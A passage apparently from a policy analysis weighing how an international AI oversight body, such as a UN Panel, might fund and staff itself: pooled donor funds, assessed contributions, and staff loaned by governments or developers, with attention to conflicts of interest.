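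If the body hired its own staff from a pooled fund, its specialists would no longer be tied to a home employer. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced money for the UN Panel so that no government's gift can be linked to a particular output. A few willing donors could set up such a fund without waiting for every member to agree on a budget, and the body could choose the best applicants from any country.

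The fund would still depend on its donors. If one donor provided half of the $20 million that replaced the loans and then left, the body would lose 40 posts, the same number as in the recall. But the body could choose which posts to cut and protect the testing team. With a reserve of two years' spending, like the one in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, it would have time to find another donor. It would also need rules on whose money to accept. The resolution that created the UN Panel invites contributions from the private sector, and a fund that took half its money from AI developers would replace one conflict of interest with another.

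Full assessed funding has the best claim to fairness, because every member pays by the same formula and nobody can treat a post as a gift. It also suits the jobs that most need protection, since career staff do not have to please a donor. But members have to agree to pay, and UN members refused the UN's digital office ten new posts in 2024, before the deepest cuts to the UN's budget. A member could also withhold its share. If it were responsible for 22% of the $50 million, the body would lose $11 million, enough for 44 posts, which is slightly worse than the recall. The member would still owe the money, though, and the body would again choose what to cut.

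A body that refuses loaned staff may also have nobody able to do the work. The British institute had hired more than 30 technical researchers after nearly a year, which suggests that people will accept lower pay for work they think important. At that rate, though, an international body would need more than six years to find 200, and it would have to recruit from many countries, some of which might discourage their citizens from joining. AI agents could take over some of the testing, but the best agents come from the companies that the body would be checking.

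An understaffed body would probably have to accept developers' own test results, and might have nobody who could tell when those results were wrong. A developer would then have more influence over the findings than it could get by lending the body one or two engineers. For the first few years, accepting loaned staff for fixed terms and barring them from certain functions looks safer than refusing loans altogether, provided that the members pay for the permanent posts on time.
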